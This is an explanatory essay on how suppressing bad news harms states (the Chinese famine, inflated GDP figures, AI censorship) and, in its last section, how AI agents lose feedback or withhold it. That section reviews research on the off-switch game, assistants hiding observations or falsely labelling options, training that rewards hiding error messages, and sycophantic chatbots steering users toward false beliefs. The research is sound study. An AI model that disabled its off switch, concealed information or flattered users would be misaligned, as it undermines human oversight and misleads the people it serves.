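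Accuracy did improve significantly when Yang added material from outside China, in the form of posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where the government could not censor them. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which Yang later co-wrote, discusses this flow of data, in which information from democracies supports repression elsewhere. A censor can therefore have a substitute source of information, as long as other countries don't censor. The substitute is imperfect because people abroad don't discuss exactly what people at home would discuss if they were free to.

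The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still treats the shortage of honest data as a basic limit on AI censorship in China, but notes that these systems can block posts before anyone reads them and carry out government orders faster. Yang's result suggests that the limit may be weaker for large language models, which learn from text written in many countries, some of it untouched by Chinese censors. He also measured how well a program recognises sensitive posts, which is different from how well a government knows public opinion. A government with a poor program could still learn what the public thinks from secret polls, while one with an accurate program might not know how many people agree with the posts it removes.

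Anastasopoulos and Lian make an argument that doesn't depend on poor data. Any system for finding dangerous people needs a threshold of suspicion for raising an alarm. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. Since active opponents are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million are real threats. A system that is right 99% of the time will catch 99 of them, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

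Anastasopoulos and Lian's conclusion that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in ten thousand, it would raise about 100 false alarms alongside the same 99 real ones. Even the less accurate system would help a police force, because it reduces a million suspects to about 10,000. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps governments sort through leads and find people they already suspect. The false alarms harm innocent people directly, but they harm the ruler only if those people, or others who hear about them, turn against him.

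The stronger part of their argument is that people adapt. They invent new slang, leave their phones at home and move from public posts to private chats. A program trained on last month's signs of dissent therefore misses newer ones, just as the manager's figure for her seals goes out of date. The government can retrain it, but the new data come from people who are already trying to evade the new version. Surveillance may also affect how citizens act together. In Nandong's model, from *State surveillance and collective dissent*, it can frighten people into silence but can also increase dissent by giving them an opportunity to coordinate.

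In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against covid restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for a censor to detect. On 7 December, the government announced the largest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the episode as a failure of control by surveillance. Economic and administrative pressures were also growing, so the protests may not have been decisive, and the leaders may have known about the anger before the protests. Either way, the government changed course quickly and stayed in power, and it later detained or put pressure on some of the protesters.

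After protests began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to identify women who broke the rules on covering their hair. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people joined the country's largest protests since 1979. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than thirty thousand people may have died. Its surveillance had failed to prevent the uprising, but the protesters suffered most of the consequences.

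## What have states lost by suppressing bad news, and who paid?

China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed more people than any other famine in history. Estimates range from 16.5 million to 45 million dead, most of them in the countryside. Officials kept reporting record harvests, and the government kept taking grain from provinces where people were starving. The famine is some of the best evidence that suppressing bad news damages a state, but Mao Zedong, who led China throughout it, was still the country's leader when he died in 1976.

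### The harvest of 1958

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The state moved farmers into communes and sent millions of them to make steel. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes what happened to people who doubted the plan. Mao made two senior planners, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, confess openly that they had been too cautious. The leader of Henan province lost his post, while a keen supporter of the Leap joined the Politburo.

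Local officials could see what Mao wanted to hear. In June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat harvest of about 15 tonnes a hectare. Other places soon claimed more, and in September Guangdong province claimed about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, more than forty times what a good modern field produces. All 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list overstated their 1958 harvest, by 13% to 308%. Together they reported about 417 million tons of grain but had harvested about 186 million.

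Leaders in Beijing knew that officials exaggerated harvests. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for this and estimated the national harvest at 425 million tons. He guaranteed Mao at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million, so even his minimum was nearly double the actual harvest. Tan couldn't correct the reports accurately because he didn't know how inflated they were, and the inflation differed greatly between provinces.

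The government planned for 1959 as if it had too much grain. It cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth and raised net exports to 4.2 million tons, the most that decade. It also took more grain from the villages than the year before, although the 1959 harvest fell by 15%.

Few other sources could correct the reports. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a food shortage. Newspapers celebrated the reported record harvests, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. Xue Muqiao, who ran the national statistics bureau, advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

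### Did Beijing know?

Fan and colleagues could not observe what the leaders knew, so they inferred it from what each level of government did. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the rest to sell back to villages that lacked food. If both knew where harvests had failed, Beijing should have taken less from those provinces, and provincial officials should have sold more back. The table shows what happened, on average, for every 100 tons a province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 level.

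| Year | Change in grain leaving the province (tons) | Change in grain sold back to villages (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1959 | +4 (could be chance) | +15 |
| 1960 | −4 (could be chance) | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

Beijing had helped provinces hit by floods in 1954 and 1956. In 1959 and 1960, provincial officials still responded to shortages, but Beijing did not. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died in 1959 and 10 million in 1960, when state granaries held 16.5 million tons of grain. Relief did not arrive until 1961, when about 2 million more died.

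To conclude from this that Beijing was ignorant, we have to assume that it would have sent help had it known. Fan and colleagues argue that it would have, because peasants were the Communist Party's main supporters and Mao knew that famines had brought down dynasties. His later behaviour fits this. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, and local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. Mao learned of it only in October 1960. He then sent colleagues to tour the country and asked his bodyguards to report on their home villages. In 1961 China took less grain from the villages and imported 5.8 million tons, up from almost none the year before.

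Other historians think Mao knew much more. Thomas Bernstein, in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), points out that Mao himself condemned the overwork and hunger in late 1958, and recognised that political pressure on officials was a major cause. He demanded improvements but would not give up the Leap. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign and the false reports. Mao purged him, began a harsh new drive against doubters and revived the Leap. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, finds in Chinese state archives that the Leap's failure was soon evident, and calls the disregard of it deliberate.

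The two accounts are partly compatible. Mao may have known in 1958 that people were starving, and then made it too dangerous for anyone to tell him how far the famine had spread. According to Fan and colleagues, Peng's fate scared officials into hiding the deaths. A few did report shortages in 1959. Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had got worse.

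But the grain transfers of 1959 are consistent with Mao being either ignorant or indifferent. If he was indifferent, knowing the truth would not have changed what he did, and the argument's fifth premise fails for the worst part of the famine. Other people's choices also mattered. Bramall (2011), in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, uses county records to argue that Mao and the central leadership were not solely responsible, though he agrees that their zeal contributed significantly to the deaths.

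### Quotas that could not respond to news

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain many of the deaths without assuming that anybody lied. They calculate that after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, when about 800 would have prevented mass deaths. People must therefore have starved because the food was unevenly distributed. Yet death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person.

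Meng and colleagues trace this to how the government set its grain quotas. It decided in advance how much to take from each place, based on harvests from two or more years earlier. In a simplified version of their example, two farming regions and a city each need 100 tons of food a year. Region A normally grows 250 tons and region B 170, but one year in five both grow 20% less. The government wants all three to have the same amount on average, so it takes 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year.

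| | Grown in a bad year | Taken | Left to eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 200 | 106 | 94 |
| Region B | 136 | 29 | 107 |

Region A goes hungry although it grows more, because its harvest has fallen by more tons and its quota has not changed. A government that knew about the bad harvest in time, and could change the quotas, could divide the 336 tons equally, with 112 for each region and 112 for the city.

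Meng and colleagues calculated how far each province's harvest fell below what the government would have expected, and compared the gap with deaths the following year. They could not trust official harvest figures from the period, so they reconstructed the harvests from weather, land and population. They estimated that inflexible quotas explain 32–43% of the famine deaths.

That figure is not an estimate of the harm from suppression. Much of the delay came from poor roads, a lack of telephones and an understaffed bureaucracy that often needed more than a year to verify a harvest. Honest officials would have faced the same obstacles. Suppression also made the delay worse, because a political purge in 1957 had sent many statisticians away for "re-education".

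The government may also have used fixed quotas because it distrusted local leaders, who before the Leap often reported too little grain so that they could keep more of it. If the quota does not depend on this year's report, they gain nothing by lying about this year's harvest. The government was protecting itself from false reports by setting the quota without them, much as Prendergast's firm gives up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. But exaggerated harvest reports from earlier years could still raise later quotas.

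Fan and colleagues object that the system had been flexible enough in 1954 and 1956, so they attribute its rigidity in 1959 to ignorance. Meng and colleagues reply, in effect, that relief in 1954 was not proportional to the losses. Neither study can show how many people would have lived if officials had told the truth.

### Famine and a free press

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people usually starve because they cannot get food, not because their country has too little of it. He later claimed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. He reasoned that newspapers show a government where people are going hungry, and elections give it a motive to feed them.

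Sen quoted a speech that Mao gave to 7,000 officials in 1962, after the famine. Mao warned them that without democracy the leaders would not understand what was happening below them and would have to rely on one-sided and incorrect material. Sen pointed out that Mao had mentioned only the information that democracy gives rulers, and not the motive to act on it. A ruler whom nobody can vote out may know about a famine and still do nothing.

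In 2002 Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess published a test of Sen's idea using records from Indian states between 1958 and 1992. When harvests failed or floods destroyed crops, states with higher newspaper circulation gave out more public food and spent more on relief. Comparing states within one country avoids many of the differences between democracies and dictatorships. But the study does not separate Sen's two reasons, because newspapers may have told state governments something new or told voters what the governments already knew.

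The claim also has possible exceptions. Olivier Rubin (2009) discussed deadly food crises under elected governments in Bihar, India, in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these cases refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a democracy has to function. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argued in the same year that even an elected government may find it politically rational to ignore hunger that affects few of its supporters. On their account, democracy should make famine deaths rarer but not rule them out.

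A country can avoid famine without a free press. China's government still controls the press, but the country has had no famine since 1961. Meng and colleagues report that the government took almost 30% of the harvest in 1960 but only about 10% by 1965, and that production later fell by 5–10% several times without causing a famine. Villages that keep more of their grain can survive a bad harvest that the government has not heard about. This also protects the government from some of the consequences of its ignorance.

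### Growth figures and night-time lights

Governments still exaggerate how well their economies are doing. In the best-known estimate, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Martinez compared the growth that 184 countries reported over about twenty years with satellite measurements of the growth in their night-time lights. Lights tend to increase with economic activity and are hard for governments to fake.

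The pattern is visible in simple averages. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, notes that lights grew by about 5% a year between 1992 and 2008 in both free and unfree countries, but the free countries reported average economic growth of 3.57% a year and the unfree ones 4.46%. In the published study, after allowing for other differences between countries, Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

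This means a state whose economy grows 3% a year would report growth of about 4.05%, not 38%. But the error compounds, and after twenty years of such reports the official economy would be about 22% larger than the real one.

The main objection is that lights might relate differently to income in dictatorships, for instance because they have more heavy industry. In the earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), Martinez found that economic structure, the quality of statistics offices, urbanisation and electrification could not explain the result. The gap was also wider in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. A difference in industry would not widen the gap before elections, so this is good evidence of manipulation.

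Lights are still an imperfect measure. In *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, Berliant and Weiss (2013) criticised the statistical model behind an influential earlier study of lights and growth, and proposed one that could account for prices. If electricity becomes cheaper, for example, people may leave more lights on without being any richer.

Democracies sometimes overstate growth too. Chan, who also used lights, found that when democracies overstated growth by 1%, voters' support for the government later rose by about 0.5%. Martinez told VOA in 2022 that journalists, opposition politicians and freedom of information requests make such exaggeration harder in a democracy. His 35% figure measures how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies, so if democracies exaggerate a little, the total exaggeration by autocracies is larger than 35%.

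These studies show that governments misinform the public, but not that rulers believe their own figures. Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, reportedly told an American diplomat in 2007 that official growth figures were "for reference only" and that he watched electricity use and other indicators instead. A ruler who publishes a growth rate of 4% while privately reading a figure of 3% is withholding information but still knows how fast the economy is growing.

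A ruler who suppresses bad news after seeing it may still deprive himself of accurate information later. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* mentions the Soviet census of 1937, whose organisers were executed because the results were unsatisfactory. Stalin had received the true count, but the people who ran the next census had a strong reason to give him a larger one.

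### Why a ruler may prefer bad advice

Repression can also lead a ruler to choose less competent advisers. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin call this process "degenerate autocracy". In their model, a dictator who represses his opponents reduces the immediate threat to his rule but makes losing office more dangerous, because his successors will want revenge. He then cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, which makes a disastrous decision more likely.

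Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler must choose between two ministers. The competent one has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 6% chance of helping to overthrow him. For the loyal one, the chances are 20% and 1%. A disaster counts as a loss of 10 for the ruler. Losing office counts as a loss of 20 if he can retire in peace, and 100 if he will go to prison or worse.

| | Expected loss if he can retire | Expected loss if he cannot |
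|---|---|---|
| Competent minister | 0.05 × 10 + 0.06 × 20 = 1.7 | 0.05 × 10 + 0.06 × 100 = 6.5 |
| Loyal minister | 0.20 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.2 | 0.20 × 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 3.0 |

A ruler who can retire picks the competent minister, but one with too many enemies to retire picks the loyal minister, even though this makes disasters four times as likely. His choice makes sense because bad advice is the smaller risk in his situation, so the argument's sixth premise is false for that decision. The harm to him comes from his earlier repression, which raised his expected loss from 1.7 to 3. Even the repression may have been worthwhile if he would have lost office without it.

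The ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model could get better information but chooses not to, whereas Wintrobe's dictator cannot find out what frightened people think. Egorov and Sonin give Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Japan's attack on the United States and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait as examples of the resulting disasters. These examples were chosen because they ended badly, so they illustrate the model but do not test it. Stalin ignored repeated warnings of Hitler's attack in 1941, and the Soviet Union suffered enormous losses as a result, but he ruled until his death twelve years later.

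### When bad performance does not remove the ruler

An incompetent ruler can also stay in power by looking competent. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman model this in *How Modern Dictators Survive*. Citizens cannot see whether their ruler is competent, so they judge by their living standards, by state propaganda and by what better-informed people say in independent media. They overthrow him if they conclude he is incompetent. He can spend money on propaganda, censorship, police or buying the silence of the elite, but all of this spending lowers the public's living standards.

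Guriev and Treisman found that an incompetent dictator can survive as long as economic shocks are not too large. His reputation may even improve while people get poorer. To see how a lack of criticism can help him, suppose citizens think he is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. They expect serious criticism to appear in one year in ten under a competent ruler, and in three years in ten under an incompetent one who censors the press. After five years without criticism, they should consider him 78% likely to be competent. An incompetent ruler has about a 17% chance of getting through five years without criticism. A more thorough censor has a better chance, and the benefit to his reputation lasts at least until citizens realise how much he is hiding.

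The public suffers from bad policy and also bears the cost of hiding it. A large enough shock can still end the arrangement, because people know when they have lost their jobs, even if the news doesn't report it.

### When the loss reaches the ruler

The false reports did great damage to Mao's economic goals but much less to his power. He had declared in 1957 that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years, and the famine forced him to reverse most of the policies he had adopted to achieve this. After party members criticised him in 1962, his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, largely sidelined him, but in 1966 Mao started the Cultural Revolution and removed Liu. In the meantime, the government had blamed the famine on bad weather and corrupt officials and had let villagers punish their local leaders.

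His survival was not unusual. Meng and colleagues note that more than 60% of twentieth-century famine deaths occurred in economies without markets, mainly in China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed up to 6.5 million people, and many observers believe the North Korean famine of the 1990s killed 2 to 3 million. None of the three governments fell as a result. The victims were mostly poor and rural, lived far from the capital and had no legal way to replace their leaders.

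A hidden famine helped bring down Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia. His government concealed the famine, in Wollo province, until a British television crew filmed it in 1973. By the following year, parts of the army had turned against him. In September 1974 the officers taking over showed the film on Ethiopian television, intercut with scenes of luxury at court, and deposed him the next day. Strikes, inflation and mutinies also contributed to his fall. People had been dying of the famine before it hurt him politically, which happened only once armed rivals could use it against him.

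A government's mistakes can also hurt it more when it has foreign rivals. A country that falls behind its neighbours may lose a war, or its citizens may notice that people abroad live better. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian governments were vulnerable to new leaders who lost faith in the system and to the example of richer, freer countries. In his view, a totalitarian world government would have no other country to be compared with and no invader to fear, so it could perform badly for a very long time and remain stable.

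This is the extreme case of Deutsch's idea that power is the ability to afford not to learn. Such a government would probably make worse mistakes than today's dictatorships, because it could no longer learn from what people in freer countries wrote or invented. But the ruler would be less likely to lose power over a mistake. Caplan's argument is a thought experiment, and no government has ever been in that situation. A global crop failure or an ambitious general could still bring down a world ruler, who might not hear about either in time.

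## What happens when AI agents lose feedback or withhold information?

Researchers can remove one signal from an AI agent, run the same task again and compare the results. No such test can show how many people would have lived through the Great Leap Forward if officials had been honest.

### Hiding an error message

Many AI agents now run on a language model, a program that has learned to write from a large collection of text. The agent works in a loop in which the model writes out some reasoning, chooses an action such as running a command, and reads the result. All of this goes into a record that the model rereads before each step. Rereading a long record takes a lot of computation, so developers look for parts they can delete.

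Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, tested the effect of hiding feedback from an agent. Each run started from the same point, after a command had failed and returned an error message. In nine runs the agent could see the message, and it always went straight to making an edit. In nine others they hid the message, and the agent always ran another command first and got the same error again.

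If hiding the message made no difference and the runs were independent, a split this clean would occur about once in 24,000 tries. But the test covered only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and one kind of error. It shows that the effect is reliable in that situation but doesn't measure how often agents encounter it. Wang and colleagues do not report any effect on the final score, so the only known drawback is an extra step.

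Losing the feedback did little harm because the error was still there to find, and the agent could get the missing information by running a command again. An agent that has lost the confirmation of a payment can't safely check whether it went through by paying again.

Deleting the agent's own reasoning did less harm, as long as the record still contained its actions and their results. On a set of 80 tasks, deleting all earlier reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100. On the full set of 260, a more selective method raised it from 69.9 to 71.8, although only the security tasks improved and the coding, office and web tasks got slightly worse. Deletion did hurt when only the deleted reasoning contained a conclusion. In one office task, removing the latest reasoning lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.76. In a separate test, once the agent had written the relevant code to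 disk, removing its reasoning did not change the score.

Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder method that keeps only a recent stretch of the record. On 40 tasks, the shortest stretch lowered the agent's score from 67.5 to 56.4, and the agent processed 56% more text, plausibly because it had to rediscover what it had lost. With a stretch four times as long, it scored 68.7. An agent can safely discard a lot of detail, but not everything.

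### Checking answers without outside help

An agent might replace outside feedback by criticising its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on the language models of the time. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide whether to change its answer.

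| Model and test | First answer correct | After review, stopping when right | After two rounds without outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Without outside feedback, the models often changed correct answers to incorrect ones. The stopping signal prevented this, which accounts for much of the improvement in the middle column. On the common-sense questions, which had five options, someone who knew only that an answer was wrong and made two different guesses among the other four would correct half the errors. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

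Asking copies of a model to criticise each other improved accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, but a majority vote among separate answers improved it more. GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with one answer, 83.0% when three copies debated and produced nine responses in total, and 88.2% with a majority vote among nine separate answers.

These results come from models that are now three years old, and even in those models the damage depended on how the request was worded. With one wording, GPT-4-Turbo's scores barely changed. Newer agents also work differently. The agent that Wang and colleagues studied could run its code and see the error, so it did not have to judge the code by rereading it. Because it had the outside feedback that the 2023 models lacked, the study does not show how well a current model would correct itself without that feedback.

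### When an opponent knows what the agent ignores

Teams often perform only slightly worse when agents cannot see what the others are doing. Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, simulated teams of two to six simple agents, which were not language models. Each agent chose a resource to cover, and the team earned the value of every resource that at least one agent covered. Wesley and Brown then stopped some agents from seeing what others were doing. These agents assumed that any teammate they could not see was doing nothing.

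Researchers tested more than 270,000 problems. In about 4% of them, the team's worst result was half the best possible or less, which never happened when all the agents could see each other. In some problems, the team had no stable arrangement. Most teams still did well, but many of the problems were easy, for instance because there were more agents than resources to cover.

Unlike these simulations, *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) includes an opponent who tries to exploit what the agent misses. The agent is a defender that moves along one edge of an 11-by-11 grid, while the opponent, an attacker, approaches from the opposite side. The attacker tries to reach the defender's edge as far from the defender as possible. At each step, the defender can use only one of two somewhat noisy sensors. One shows the attacker's sideways position,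 and the other shows its distance from the defender's edge.

The defender chooses the sensor that seems more useful, given how it expects the attacker to behave. A sensible attacker facing a fully informed defender would not move sideways early, because the defender would have time to follow. The defender therefore rarely checks the attacker's sideways position at first, so an attacker who knows this can move sideways early unnoticed.

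| What the defender can see | Attacker's behaviour | Defender's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Best play | −0.894 |
| One sensor at a time | As the defender expects | −0.958 |
| One sensor at a time | Exploits the defender's beliefs | −2.876 |

The defender loses 0.064 by using one sensor at a time against the attacker it expects, but 1.98, about thirty times as much, against an attacker that exploits this. An agent that calculates which information it can safely ignore may therefore be badly wrong if its opponents can make the same calculation.

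Checking the sideways position more often did not immediately help the defender, which at first treated accurate readings as noise because they did not fit its model of the attacker. Karabag and colleagues also tested 100 randomly generated games, in which the attacker gained from exploiting the defender's beliefs even when the defender chose its sensors at random. The random audits discussed earlier therefore help only if the agent revises its model when an audit contradicts it.

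The attacker in these games knows what the defender's sensors have shown and exactly how the defender reasons. A real opponent would have to guess at both, and would sometimes guess wrong.

### The off-switch game

An assistant can also lack information about what the person it works for wants. Her objections then serve as feedback, which the assistant loses if it silences her.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI assistant would gain by leaving its off switch alone. In their model, the assistant has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human, propose the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the assistant off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The assistant's only goal is to do what is best for her, but it isn't certain what that is.

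Suppose an assistant at the valve factory wants to reorganise deliveries. The manager gains 10 if the plan suits her and loses 10 if it does not. If the assistant is 70% sure the plan suits her, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, she allows the plan only when it suits her, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The table also shows what happens if she sometimes makes the wrong choice.

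| Assistant's confidence in the plan | Acts at once | Waits, and she never errs | Waits, and she errs 10% of the time | Waits, and she errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

With these payoffs, the assistant gains by waiting whenever the manager is less likely to make a mistake than the plan is to turn out bad. An assistant that is certain the plan is good gains nothing by waiting, even if the manager is infallible, and loses on average if she ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows where it should go and the toddler has poor judgment, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

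They point out that the case of a perfectly rational human is closely analogous to the theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected payoff. Her decision tells the assistant whether the plan is good. For an assistant whose estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derived a more general formula:

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × P(she overrules the assistant)

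Here r measures how strongly her decision responds to the plan's true value. It is the average increase in the chance that she allows the plan for each extra unit it is worth to her. The second term is what the assistant would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Waiting is better for the assistant only if her decisions contain enough information to outweigh that loss.

Later work reached similar conclusions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates her preferences and the assistant estimates them. The assistant never disables its off switch if she is fully rational, but if she is not, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. However, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an assistant that is too unsure of what the human wants is too inefficient to be useful, so developers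 can't just make it as uncertain as possible.

An assistant that is certain of its plans can still lose by silencing its manager, although the argument's fifth premise seems to fail in its case because nothing she said would change what it thought best. Its certainty may be mistaken. Suppose it is 100% sure of plans that suit her only 70% of the time, and that she is infallible. Each time it acts without asking her, it loses 3, measured by its own goal of serving her, and it has removed the objections that would have revealed the error. Even an assistant that knew her wishes perfectly could lose by silencing her, since she might know something about the world that it did not, such as that a supplier had gone bankrupt.

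### When a loyal assistant hides information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines when an assistant would withhold information from a human whose goal it shares completely. The assistant and the human can see different parts of the situation. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if it gives her a less informative signal, as defined by Blackwell's ordering, than she would have received from another action with otherwise identical effects.

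A loyal assistant often has good reason to reveal more. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs a program on a remote computer that keeps no log by default, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the program works and loses 2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment would lose her 0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant switches on the log, she runs the experiment only after a success, and her expected payoff is 0.5. But they also cite earlier work showing that training an assistant to get good ratings from people can reward it for hiding error messages.

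They found three situations in which even a loyal assistant may hide something.

The assistant may hide information because it has no better way to pass on what it knows. Suppose a human has to choose from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can't send her a message, it can delete the incompatible versions from the list. If two of ten versions work, a random choice from the full list succeeds 20% of the time, while a random choice from the shortened list always succeeds. She learns less about which versions exist, but if she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer that any missing version would not work. Emmons and colleagues proved that the assistant never needs to hide information in this way if it has no private information, or if it can freely tell her everything it knows.

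An assistant may also hide information from a human to learn what she prefers. In another example, a human chooses between two computers that both use ordinary processors. She cares a lot about whether a computer has ordinary or graphics processors, but the assistant does not know which she prefers. If it falsely labels one of the two as having graphics processors, her choice reveals her preference, which the assistant can use in later decisions. The assistant loses this reason to deceive her if she can tell it what she prefers.

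Finally, full information may lead her to make worse decisions. Suppose she has to choose between two settings. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual and a short summary both identify the better setting, but only the manual includes how much better it is. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose more carelessly when they think less is at stake. With the sensitivity to stakes in their example, she picks the better setting 73% of the time if she knows the difference is 1, 99.9% if she knows it is 7, and 98.2% if she knows only that it averages 4. Her expected payoff is about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. That gain is less than 2%, and it depends on the assumption about how people make mistakes.

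Hiding information can also keep a human from using knowledge that only she has. Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing among five products, each worth the sum of two qualities. The human could see one quality, and the assistant could sometimes see the other. The assistant could communicate only by hiding products. For example, product A might score 0.9 on the human's quality and 0.2 on the assistant's, while product B scores 0.3 and 0.5. The assistant sees only the 0.2 and the 0.5, so it hides A. The human then chooses B, worth 0.8, even though A is worth 1.1.

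In the simulations, hiding products always lowered the average payoff when the assistant had no private information. Hiding products helped more as the assistant's private information increased, but hiding too many still did harm unless the customer was choosing almost at random. The assistant shared the customer's goal, so any loss to her was also a loss to the assistant. A company whose assistant steers customers towards its own products doesn't have that reason to be careful.

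### A chatbot that agrees too much

A chatbot that tends to agree with whatever its user says can mislead her without deliberately hiding anything. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Journalists and campaigners have described people who came to believe bizarre ideas during long conversations with chatbots, and one group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model to test whether such a user must be reasoning badly. A woman wants to know whether a claim is true, and starts out thinking it equally likely to be true or false. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current beliefs. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one.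 Sometimes it picks one at random and reports it honestly. The rest of the time it reports whatever evidence best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to make that evidence up.

She updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, but assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. Each answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of one side by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. She becomes over 99% sure of the falsehood once she has received twelve more answers for it than for the truth. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this ever happening is less than 1%. Chandra and colleagues found that with a chatbot that always flatters her, it happens within 100 rounds in half of all conversations. Her first random opinion determines which side she ends up believing, because each answer makes her more likely to repeat it.

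Even a chatbot that flattered users in only one round in ten misled significantly more of them than an impartial chatbot did. A chatbot that made up answers at random did less harm than one that made up answers to agree with the user, so the agreement itself adds to the harm.

Forbidding the chatbot to say anything false reduces the problem, but a user who hears only true statements can still become sure of something false. An impartial chatbot gives her evidence for the falsehood 40% of the time. If she has just stated the falsehood, a flattering chatbot can choose between two true pieces of evidence, and at least one will support her 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time.

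Warning the user that the chatbot may flatter her also helps. Chandra and colleagues gave a second kind of user a correct model of the chatbot's behaviour, but left her to work out how often it flattered her. She went wrong much less often. She could detect heavy flattery when the chatbot made things up, but had more trouble when it chose which true facts to tell her.

This second result is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. A standard result in probability limits how often someone with a correct model can become confident of a falsehood. This user's chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over all the degrees of flattery she considers possible. The failure rate of one half applies only to a user who is wrong about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues point out that a small risk still matters when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

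Chandra and colleagues' model also reduces every belief to a yes-or-no question and gives the user no other source of information, though in practice a friend, a newspaper or a doctor would often correct her. They chose the figures for the evidence arbitrarily, but report that other values give a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, how often such spirals happen to real people is still an open question.

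The harm in this model falls on the user. The chatbot's only aim in each round is to support what she says, so it succeeds even when she ends up believing something false. Its developer may suffer later if she stops trusting the chatbot or sues, but the model includes neither possibility.

### Would a far more capable system need human reports?

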